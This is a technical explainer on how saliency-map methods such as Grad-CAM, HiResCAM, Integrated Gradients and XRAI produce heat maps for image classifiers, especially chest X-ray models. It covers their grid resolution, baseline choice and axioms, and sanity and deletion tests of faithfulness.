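Chapagai and colleagues used DenseNet-121, the same type of network as CheXNet, on X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels. Its last layer produces 1,024 feature maps of only 10 by 10 cells, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the X-ray is 35 cm wide, each square is 3.5 cm across, larger than the 3 cm upper limit for a lung nodule. Each cell in CheXNet's 7 by 7 grid would be 5 cm across.

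The software smooths the 10 by 10 map as it enlarges it, so the overlay doesn't look like a grid. One active cell becomes a soft blob up to 64 pixels wide, and the blob's size and shape come from the enlargement. A 1 cm nodule and a 3 cm nodule could produce the same blob, which wouldn't show where in the cell the nodule was.

A finer grid can make localisation more accurate. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the last layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which changed the grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. With five guesses per image, the localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the network became slightly worse at classification. A 14 by 14 grid is still coarse for thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps of this size to help train a network to outline objects, the network missed the thin frames of bicycles in one photograph.

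A lesion can be smaller than one cell of the grid. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* (Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that reduce a 512-pixel X-ray to 16 by 16 cells, each covering 0.39% of the image. A third of the tumours in the training set were smaller than one cell, covering 0.31% of the X-ray or less. The average overlap between the heat maps and experts' outlines, measured as intersection over union, was between 0.06 and 0.10 for every network and method tested. These scores are low partly because the study always counted the top 15% of pixels as highlighted, so a tumour covering 0.31% of the image could score at most 0.02, even if the highlighted area contained all of it.

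The second problem is that a cell's value also depends on pixels outside the area it covers. Each 3 by 3 convolution extends a cell's reach by one cell in every direction. The last block of DenseNet-121 contains sixteen such convolutions, and the grid is only ten cells wide, so in principle every cell can depend on the whole X-ray. Nearby pixels usually have the most influence, but a marker letter in the corner could still affect a cell that the overlay places on the lung.

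The sum identity is therefore exact for the cells of the last feature maps, but not for the pixels. Anyone who lays the map over the X-ray also assumes that each cell's information came from the tissue directly below it.

### When the network does not end in average pooling

Averaging the gradient loses no information in CheXNet, because the gradient is the same in every cell. In other networks, the same pattern may count for a class in one part of the image and against it in another, and averaging removes this difference. Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM can then highlight places the network did not use.

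Consider a network with one feature map and a linear layer that has a separate weight for each cell. The bias is 0 and the feature map is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

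The table shows what the two methods produce for three sets of weights, before either method drops negative values. Semicolons separate the rows of each grid.

| Weights of the cells | Score | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1; 1, 1) | 3 | (0, 0; 0, 0) | (−1, 0; 0, 4) |
| (1, 1; 0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0; 0, 2) | (1, 0; 0, 0) |
| (1, 1; 1, −1) | −3 | (0.5, 0; 0, 2) | (1, 0; 0, −4) |

In the top row, the bottom-right cell provides all the evidence for the class, but the weights average zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. In the middle row, the network ignores the bottom half of the grid, yet the Grad-CAM map peaks there. In the last row, the map peaks on the cell that counts most against the class. The HiResCAM values add up to the score in every row.

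Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for any network that ends in one fully connected layer. The score of such a network is the bias plus the sum of every cell's value times its weight. The gradient at each cell equals its weight, so HiResCAM shows the terms of that sum. If the network averages its feature maps first, as ResNets and DenseNets do, HiResCAM, CAM and Grad-CAM all give the same picture. If it has several fully connected layers, as VGG-16 does, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to be exact.

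Draelos and Carin also applied both methods to a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. In two examples of lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the chest wall. A doctor would probably have concluded from the Grad-CAM maps that the network was relying on the wrong organ. The examples don't show how often this happens.

People may still prefer a map that is less faithful to the network. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from a network with no average pooling. The Grad-CAM maps were the less faithful ones for this network, but for most types of object, the workers more often judged them to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. The Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines, perhaps because averaging spreads the map beyond the parts that the network used.

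Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a realistic network. In a version of VGG-16, they permanently set to zero the weights that connect the bottom nine of the fourteen rows of its last feature maps to the rest of the network. As a result, the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network's top five predictions still included the right answer for 87.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 90.4% without this change.

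They made 200 test images with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. They measured how much of each map's strength fell in the strip, on a scale where 0 means none and a completely even map would score 0.49. On the 100 images that joined two photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.23 and HiResCAM scored 0. The Grad-CAM maps coloured an animal that had no influence on the answer because the feature maps had high values there.

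HiResCAM's maps had the opposite problem. They were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although much of that area affected the output. Each grid cell depends on a wide area of the image, which is also why the overlay is imprecise. Pixels just above the blocked strip therefore influence cells further up the grid, but HiResCAM's maps don't show that influence.

### Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

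Grad-CAM has many variants, most of which calculate the weights differently. Grad-CAM++ is meant to work better when an image contains several objects of the same class. It uses only positive gradients and weights them with a more complicated formula. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, defended leaving out negative gradients by showing that a version with them did worse than ordinary Grad-CAM on 2,510 photographs. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found that the formula is poorly justified and numerically unstable, and that its results are very close to those of Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero.

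This simplification makes it easier to see what Grad-CAM++ leaves out. In a network with average pooling, setting negative gradients to zero removes every feature map with a negative weight. Suppose one cell contains 4 points of evidence for pneumonia and 3 points against. Grad-CAM gives the cell a value of 1, but the version with only positive gradients gives it 4. For the bone tumours, the choice between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ hardly mattered, as their average overlap with the experts' outlines differed by less than 0.01 on any one network.

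*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) doesn't use gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask, leaving visible only the regions where the feature map is high. It then runs each masked image through the network and gives larger weights to feature maps whose masks produce a higher class score. For DenseNet-121, this takes 1,024 extra runs per X-ray. A softmax makes all the weights positive, so Score-CAM can't show evidence against the class either. It still uses one weight for each whole feature map, and it scored 0.20 in the blocked strip, only slightly better than Grad-CAM.

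To sharpen Grad-CAM's coarse map, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged it and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided BackProp map. They called the result Guided Grad-CAM. In photographs with two types of object, 43 crowd workers correctly identified which type a Guided Grad-CAM picture was meant to show 61% of the time, compared with 44% for Guided BackProp alone. But all of the class information comes from the coarse map, while the fine detail comes from Guided BackProp, which largely redraws the edges in the image. If a bright area in the coarse map covers both a rib and a nodule, Guided Grad-CAM may show both sharply, even if the model's score depended only on the nodule.

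### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM needs a grid whose cells roughly keep their positions in the image and feed into the score. Vision transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks, don't always have one. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, attention mixes information from every token into every other. The network also has a class token, which doesn't represent any part of the image, and it computes the final score from this token alone.

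After the last round of attention, changing a patch token no longer affects the score, so the gradient for every patch is zero and Grad-CAM at the last layer is blank. The usual solution is to compute the map where the tokens enter the last block, since they can still influence the class token there. Chapagai and colleagues did this with ViT-B/16, which cuts a 320-pixel X-ray into 400 patches.

The resulting map has a finer grid, 20 by 20, but is less well justified. Attention can give each patch a different influence on the score, and Grad-CAM averages these differences away, as it does in networks with a separate weight for each cell. The sum identity no longer holds. The patches have also exchanged information in eleven earlier rounds of attention, so a token's numbers may reflect tissue elsewhere in the image.

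Grad-CAM's maps for ViT-B/16 were close to uniform, with little more colour per unit of area on the chest than on the rest of the X-ray. A comparison with LIME and SHAP suggests that the problem is at least partly with Grad-CAM, and makes it less likely that the network really relied on the whole image. Across X-rays, LIME and SHAP scores for how concentrated the evidence was on the chest were moderately correlated (0.51 to 0.62), while Grad-CAM scores were only weakly correlated with either (0.08 to 0.22).

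Results on photographs are more mixed. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and on several kinds of transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images with precise object outlines. They measured how much of the map fell on the object (a random map would score 0.18) and how much the map changed when the image changed slightly.

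| Network | Share of map on the object | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| ViT-B/16 (class token) | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Swin-B (attention within small windows) | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (simplified global attention) | 0.27 | 1.70 |

On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM found the object almost as well as on ResNet-50, but the maps were about seven times less stable. Grad-CAM had few problems on Swin-B, probably because its design is closer to a convolutional network's. Swin-B has no class token and averages a final grid of 7 by 7 cells to get the score, so the sum identity applies again.

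EfficientViT-B2 also ends in a 7 by 7 grid, but its maps were not much better than random at finding the object. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to its form of attention, which lets every cell use information from the whole image and leaves the final feature maps much flatter than Swin's. Grad-CAM therefore needs a grid whose cells still correspond to places in the image. The objects in these photographs filled 18% of the picture on average, far more than most lesions do, so even the better results may not carry over to X-rays.

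## How does Integrated Gradients produce a map?

Integrated Gradients gives every pixel its own value, so it avoids the coarse grid of Grad-CAM. It starts from a reference image called the baseline, often all black, and measures how much each pixel adds to the class score as the baseline gradually turns into the real image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to deal with saturation, which leaves a plain gradient map blank wherever the score has stopped rising. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, it remains the most widely used of the methods that add up gradients along a path.

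### From the baseline to the image

With a black baseline, the images along the path are dimmed copies of the X-ray, from completely black to full brightness. The network calculates every pixel's gradient for each copy. The method then averages each pixel's gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's brightness in the X-ray and in the baseline. If $F$ is the class score, $x$ the image and $x'$ the baseline, pixel $i$ gets

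$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position along the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has a single input, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its score rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map shows nothing. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline of 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives 1, the whole change in the score.

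In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the single-input example, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value. They advised checking that the pixel values add up to the change in the score, and taking more steps if they don't. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes running the same check on every image, with up to 30,000 steps for difficult ones.

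Some steps contribute more to the map than others. In an example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an ImageNet classifier's score rose steeply near the black end of the path and then flattened. In such cases, most of the map comes from copies of the image that are much darker than the photographs the network was trained on, and the network's gradients may be unreliable for those copies.

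The result also depends on the baseline. Take the score $F = x_1 x_2$ and a two-pixel image with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, which scores 6. Each pixel's gradient is the current value of the other pixel. From the baseline (0, 0), the gradients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ average 1.5 and 1, so the pixels get $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ and $3 \times 1 = 3$. From the baseline (2, 0), $x_1$ doesn't change, so it gets 0. The gradient for $x_2$ stays at 2, so $x_2$ gets $3 \times 2 = 6$.

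Both baselines have a score of 0 and both pairs of values add up to 6, but one map compares the image with a state where both pixels are black, and the other with a state where only $x_2$ is black. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this dependence on the baseline as a possible advantage, because an explicit baseline makes the comparison clear. This helps doctors only if the software shows which baseline it used.

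### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues didn't think that experiments could settle which attribution method was best. If a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the method or with the model, and erasing pixels to find out creates unnatural images. They therefore listed properties, or axioms, that a good method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one pixel only and have different scores, that pixel gets a value other than zero.
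- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same score for every possible image get the same maps.
- Completeness: the pixel values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- Dummy: a pixel that never affects the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model's score is a weighted sum of two networks' scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.
- Symmetry: if swapping two pixels never changes the score, and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal values in the map.

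Integrated Gradients has all six properties. Guided BackProp fails the sensitivity test in the single-input example, because the ReLU is inactive at $x = 2$ and blocks the signal. It also lacks implementation invariance. The scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ are always equal, and at $x = 1$ both have a gradient of 1. But Guided BackProp blocks the negative signal in the second network, so it gives 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

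Completeness means that the map's pixel values add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. If an X-ray has a pneumonia score of 2 and a black image has a score of −1, the values add up to 3. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero, so that the values add up to roughly the image's own score. They added that a near-zero score isn't enough, since someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero. They said the baseline should also contain no signal, and considered a black image a natural choice for object recognition.

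### Shapley values and the uniqueness claim

Integrated Gradients is closely related to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines a version for networks called Baseline Shapley. It switches the pixels one at a time from their baseline values to their real values, records how much the score changes at each switch, and averages over every possible order. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) gives the formula for $n$ inputs:

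$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all pixels, and $v(S)$ is the score of an image that takes the pixels in $S$ from the X-ray and the rest from the baseline.

For $x_1 x_2$ and the baseline (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives all 6 points to whichever pixel switches last, so each gets 3 on average, as with Integrated Gradients. The methods give different results for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of the two values. For the image (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the full point to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. Baseline Shapley gives each pixel half a point. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

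Shapley values have practical drawbacks for images. Switching on CheXNet's 50,176 pixels one by one, in just one order, would take about 50,000 runs of the network, and the half-switched images could look very different from anything in the training data. Integrated Gradients corresponds to an extension of Shapley values called the Aumann–Shapley value, which raises all the inputs together.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was unique, based on two claims that turned out to be too strong. The first was that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from the baseline to the image, satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. The second was that the straight line is the only one of these routes that preserves symmetry.

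The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a joint project. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out that the theorem assumes costs never fall when someone demands more, but a class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter. They built a counterexample from a path that doubles back, then added an axiom to repair the claim. The axiom says that if the score never falls on any direct route from the baseline to the image, no pixel may get a negative value. The only methods left are those that use a path that never doubles back, or average over such paths.

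Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, disproved the claim about straight lines. The symmetry axiom applies only when the two pixels have matching values, so a path may curve whenever they differ. They also found that the proof of completeness had overlooked points where a network with ReLUs has no gradient, and they supplied conditions under which completeness holds. They still defended the straight line as the simplest path that works.

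Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, answered the critics with four new sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. One set combines symmetry with the requirement that the map stay the same when a pixel's scale changes, for example from 0–1 to 0–255, in both the image and the baseline. These theorems give the method a sound mathematical basis, but they all assume that a baseline has already been chosen, so two hospitals using different baselines could satisfy every axiom and still produce different maps of the same X-ray from the same network.

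### A black baseline and a collapsed lung

Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel with the same value as the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no importance, just as they do when each gradient is multiplied by the pixel's own value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients would give blood sugar no importance.

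On an X-ray, the dark air beside a collapsed lung is close in brightness to a black baseline. Suppose black is 0, white is 1, the air has a brightness of 0.05 and a rib has 0.8. If their average gradients are equal, the rib pixel gets 16 times as much credit as the air pixel. The map could still highlight the thin bright edge of the collapsed lung, but the air beside it would get little credit. Lung infected with pneumonia usually looks brighter than healthy lung, so it would get more credit for the same average gradient.

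The same problem affects retinal photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and in their example the edges of the lesions got positive values and the interiors negative ones. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) warns that with a black baseline, a nearly black lesion gets almost no importance.

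Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, compared baselines on 263 X-rays of collapsed lungs and 277 brain scans with tumours, all with expert outlines. As the formula implies, a white baseline did slightly better on the X-rays, and a black one did much better on the brain scans, where most tumours were bright.

### Other baselines

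A simple remedy is to average the maps from a black and a white baseline. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, argue that this gives every pixel an equal chance, because its distances from black and from white always add up to 1. But the two differences have opposite signs, so they can cancel. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the average would equal the map from a mid-grey baseline, and mid-grey pixels would get zero. In a real network the cancellation is less exact.

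Another possible baseline is a blurred copy of the image, which removes detail but keeps the overall brightness of each area. It gives higher scores to pixels that differ from their neighbours, so the edge of a large, even patch of dark air would score higher than the middle. A baseline of random noise doesn't favour any colour, but some of its pixels match the image by chance, which leaves gaps in the map.

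Expected Gradients uses many real images as baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as the average Integrated Gradients map over baselines from the training data, $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

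To estimate it, the software repeatedly picks a random training image and a random point on the path from that image to the patient's, calculates the gradient there, and averages the results. The values add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score of the baseline images. The method therefore compares the patient with the average training patient, who is not necessarily healthy. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, giving equal weight to the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) produces 1.5 and 4.5, which average the results of two different comparisons.

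In Erion and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, Expected Gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 measures, mostly by small margins. It needs more samples before its attributions sum to the correct total. Two of its developers, Janizek and Lee, later worked with DeGrave on *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), which used saliency maps to look for shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers.

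Geiger and colleagues propose creating a separate baseline for each patient. A generative model redraws the scan as it might look without the disease, and Integrated Gradients compares the real scan with this healthy version. The table shows the results for their diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while guiding the result towards a healthy image. The ranking score measures how well the map ranks pixels inside the expert's outline above those outside, and a perfect score is 1.

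| Baseline | Collapsed lung: ranking score | Collapsed lung: share of map outside outline | Brain tumour: ranking score | Brain tumour: share of map outside outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.12 | 92% | 0.39 | 65% |
| White | 0.15 | 90% | 0.21 | 84% |
| Blurred | 0.14 | 87% | 0.21 | 81% |
| Random noise | 0.07 | 94% | 0.21 | 82% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.12 | 92% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Generated healthy version | 0.15 | 85% | 0.44 | 60% |

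The generated baseline did best or tied for best on every measure, but even its X-ray maps put 85% of their strength outside the collapsed area. This may be partly because the generated X-rays weren't very good. The diffusion model changed pixels inside the outline only about twice as much as those outside, compared with about five times as much in brain scans. Expected Gradients did no better than a black baseline on the X-rays, although it avoids the problem of a single baseline colour.

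These scores measure localisation (whether a map highlights the right area), not faithfulness (whether it shows what the network used). Geiger and colleagues also tried deleting the highlighted pixels, but the results depended on what replaced them. A map trimmed to the expert's outline didn't consistently score best, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have used information outside the outline.

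A healthy-looking baseline could hide a shortcut. Suppose a network's score is $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for a chest drain and $x_2$ for the air around a collapsed lung, and the real image is (2, 3). A baseline that removes the air but keeps the drain is (2, 0). It gives the drain zero credit, even though removing the drain from the real image would lower the score from 6 to 0. A generator that has learned what healthy people look like might erase the drain as well, and then the drain could appear in the map. The baseline whose map best matches the expert's outline is therefore not always the best one for checking the network.

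### Other paths

Integrated Gradients maps can still be speckled, because sharp changes in the gradient along the path leave noise in the sum. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight path with one that changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, which avoids some of this noise. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists many other paths, including one that gradually sharpens a blurred image and several that use generative models to keep the intermediate images realistic. In Geiger and colleagues' tests with a black baseline, Guided Integrated Gradients got the same scores as the straight path to two decimal places, which suggests that the baseline was the bigger problem.

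*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line but averages the attributions from baselines at different points along it. This gives more weight to gradients near the real image, where the intermediate images look more natural. But it can bring saturation back. In the single-input example, with baselines spread evenly along the line, the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25, because half of the baselines already have the full score. The attributions also no longer add up to the difference in score between the image and the original baseline.

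Averaging over more paths doesn't make the individual intermediate images more realistic. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) notes that methods with random paths or many baselines still evaluate the network one intermediate image at a time. With Expected Gradients, an intermediate image could be a blend of two patients' chest images.

### XRAI and regions

XRAI reduces the noise by summing Integrated Gradients over regions instead of showing single pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues designed it after finding that Integrated Gradients could overlook a decisive pixel. They built two-pixel scores that peaked when both pixels had a value of 127 and fell sharply if either one changed. Both pixels were equally important at the peak, but Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them zero because the path crossed areas far from the peak, where the score behaved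 differently. Larger regions gave more reliable results. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, individual pixels had a mix of positive and negative values for "cat", but the sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

XRAI has four steps:

1. Divide the image into overlapping segments six times, from fine to coarse, and widen each segment by five pixels so that it includes its edges.
2. Calculate Integrated Gradients with black and white baselines and combine the results.
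3. Find the segment with the highest total per unit of area and add it to the map.
4. Repeat until the segments run out or cover the whole image. The order in which they were added ranks their importance.

XRAI segments the image by its colours and edges, so a sharp outline in an XRAI map, like one in a Guided BackProp map, doesn't show that the network recognised the outlined shape. On an X-ray, a faint infection without clear borders might share a segment with healthy lung. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which applies XRAI to phone screens, warns that regions can hide important details and that users need practice to read the maps.

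### What completeness guarantees

Completeness guarantees that the pixel values add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, so the raw values are in the same units as the score. If the whole map adds up to 3 points and the pixels in one patch add up to 2, the method assigns 2 of the 3 points to that patch. This is more informative than a Grad-CAM colour, provided that the software doesn't rescale each map to its own maximum before drawing it.

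But completeness alone is a weak requirement, because a method that gave all 3 points to a pixel in the corner would also satisfy it. The other axioms rule out many such methods, but they don't guarantee that the values predict how the model's output would change if part of the image changed.

In the $x_1 x_2$ example, each pixel gets 3 of the 6 points from a black baseline, but blacking out either one removes all 6. The score depends on the combination of the two pixels, which a map with one number per pixel can't show. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

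Integrated Gradients can also give a pixel a nonzero value even though blacking it out doesn't change the network's output. In the two-pixel network used earlier to compare gradients with Guided BackProp, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives −2 and 5, the same as multiplying each gradient by its pixel value, so it is equally misleading about the effect of blacking out $x_1$. Researchers have since proved more general limits on what such maps can predict. To find out whether a diagnosis would change without the highlighted patch, a doctor needs someone to alter the patch and run the network again.

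## Does a map show what the model used?

Researchers can't check a heat map against what a deep network relied on, because no record of that exists. Instead, they alter the network or the image and see how the map or the output changes.

### Scrambling the network

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the network's trained weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the first. After each step they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing.

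Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps but hardly changed the Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM maps, even when every weight was random. With those last two methods, a viewer would have seen much the same picture from a trained network as from an untrained one. This fits the argument by Nie and colleagues that Guided BackProp partly reconstructs the input image.

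With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird in one photograph was still visible after several steps of scrambling the model's layers. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when the comparison ignored minus signs, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture.

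Grad-CAM passed, but by one of the four similarity measures, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as Guided BackProp's did.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network, and its Grad-CAM maps were more fragmented. The Guided BackProp maps changed visibly but still marked most of a handwritten digit as positively important, and the digit's shape was still clear in the Integrated Gradients maps. Someone judging by eye could have accepted either of these as a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned random labels.

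### Objections to the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorted these results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and correct maps of the two would then look alike. They designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object for each network, and both maps looked different from a random network's.

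Guided BackProp can therefore depend on a network's weights. But the networks in this comparison could differ in every layer, including early layers that might filter out the irrelevant object. So the result doesn't show that Guided BackProp depends on the later layers, which combine the evidence into a diagnosis.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also object, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that the test rewards noise. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between two maps, depends on how far their values rise and fall together. The values in two maps of random noise don't, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score on the test. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well.

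Scrambling the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Some networks, such as ResNets, have skip connections that copy values past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet, the class scores before and after were still correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. Even without skip connections, strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay dominant when they pass through random weights above. If every value in one group is at least ten times every value in a second group of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula gives at most about a 3% chance that the second group makes the larger positive contribution under random weights.

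They also found that the sanity checks and tests on images ranked the methods differently. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. Guided BackProp clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both when they scrambled the network. A map that reproduces strong edges can do well on the blurring test because blurring those edges often lowers confidence, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

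Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes, but they recommend using the test only as a pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass. Guided BackProp's maps of ordinary photographs barely change when the network's weights are randomised, and that is still a good reason not to use it to explain a diagnosis. But a map that changes a great deal deserves no more credit than one that changes moderately.

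### Deletion and insertion

Tests that alter the image leave the trained network unchanged, which makes them more relevant to a product in use. In a deletion test, the tester removes the regions that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the model's confidence after each step. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked regions first. The score for both tests is the area under the confidence curve.

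Suppose a model's confidence in pneumonia is 90%, and the tester deletes the X-ray a quarter at a time. If the deletions follow one map, the confidence falls to 30% and then to 10%, where it stays for the last two steps. If they follow another, it falls to 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%. The areas under the two confidence curves are 0.25 and 0.55, so the first map did better. For insertion, a larger area is better.

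An X-ray with a quarter blacked out is unlike any image in the model's training data, so the model's confidence might fall because the missing region mattered or because the image is unusual. The black patch might even resemble disease. A model that detects collapsed lungs could respond to a blacked-out area of healthy lung as if it were the dark air around a collapsed one.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network had failed mainly because it had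 never seen such images.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), builds this retraining into the test:

1. Calculate a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the map was at finding useful pixels.

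Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of method, dataset and percentage of pixels removed. The table shows the accuracy after they removed the top 90% of pixels. The edge detector doesn't use the network.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
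| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided BackProp | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |

The three best-known methods did worse than choosing pixels at random, partly because this ranking puts pixels with large negative values last, as if they were unimportant. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, which removes the signs, the same methods did slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared maps of many noisy copies, did far better and tended to remove whole objects.

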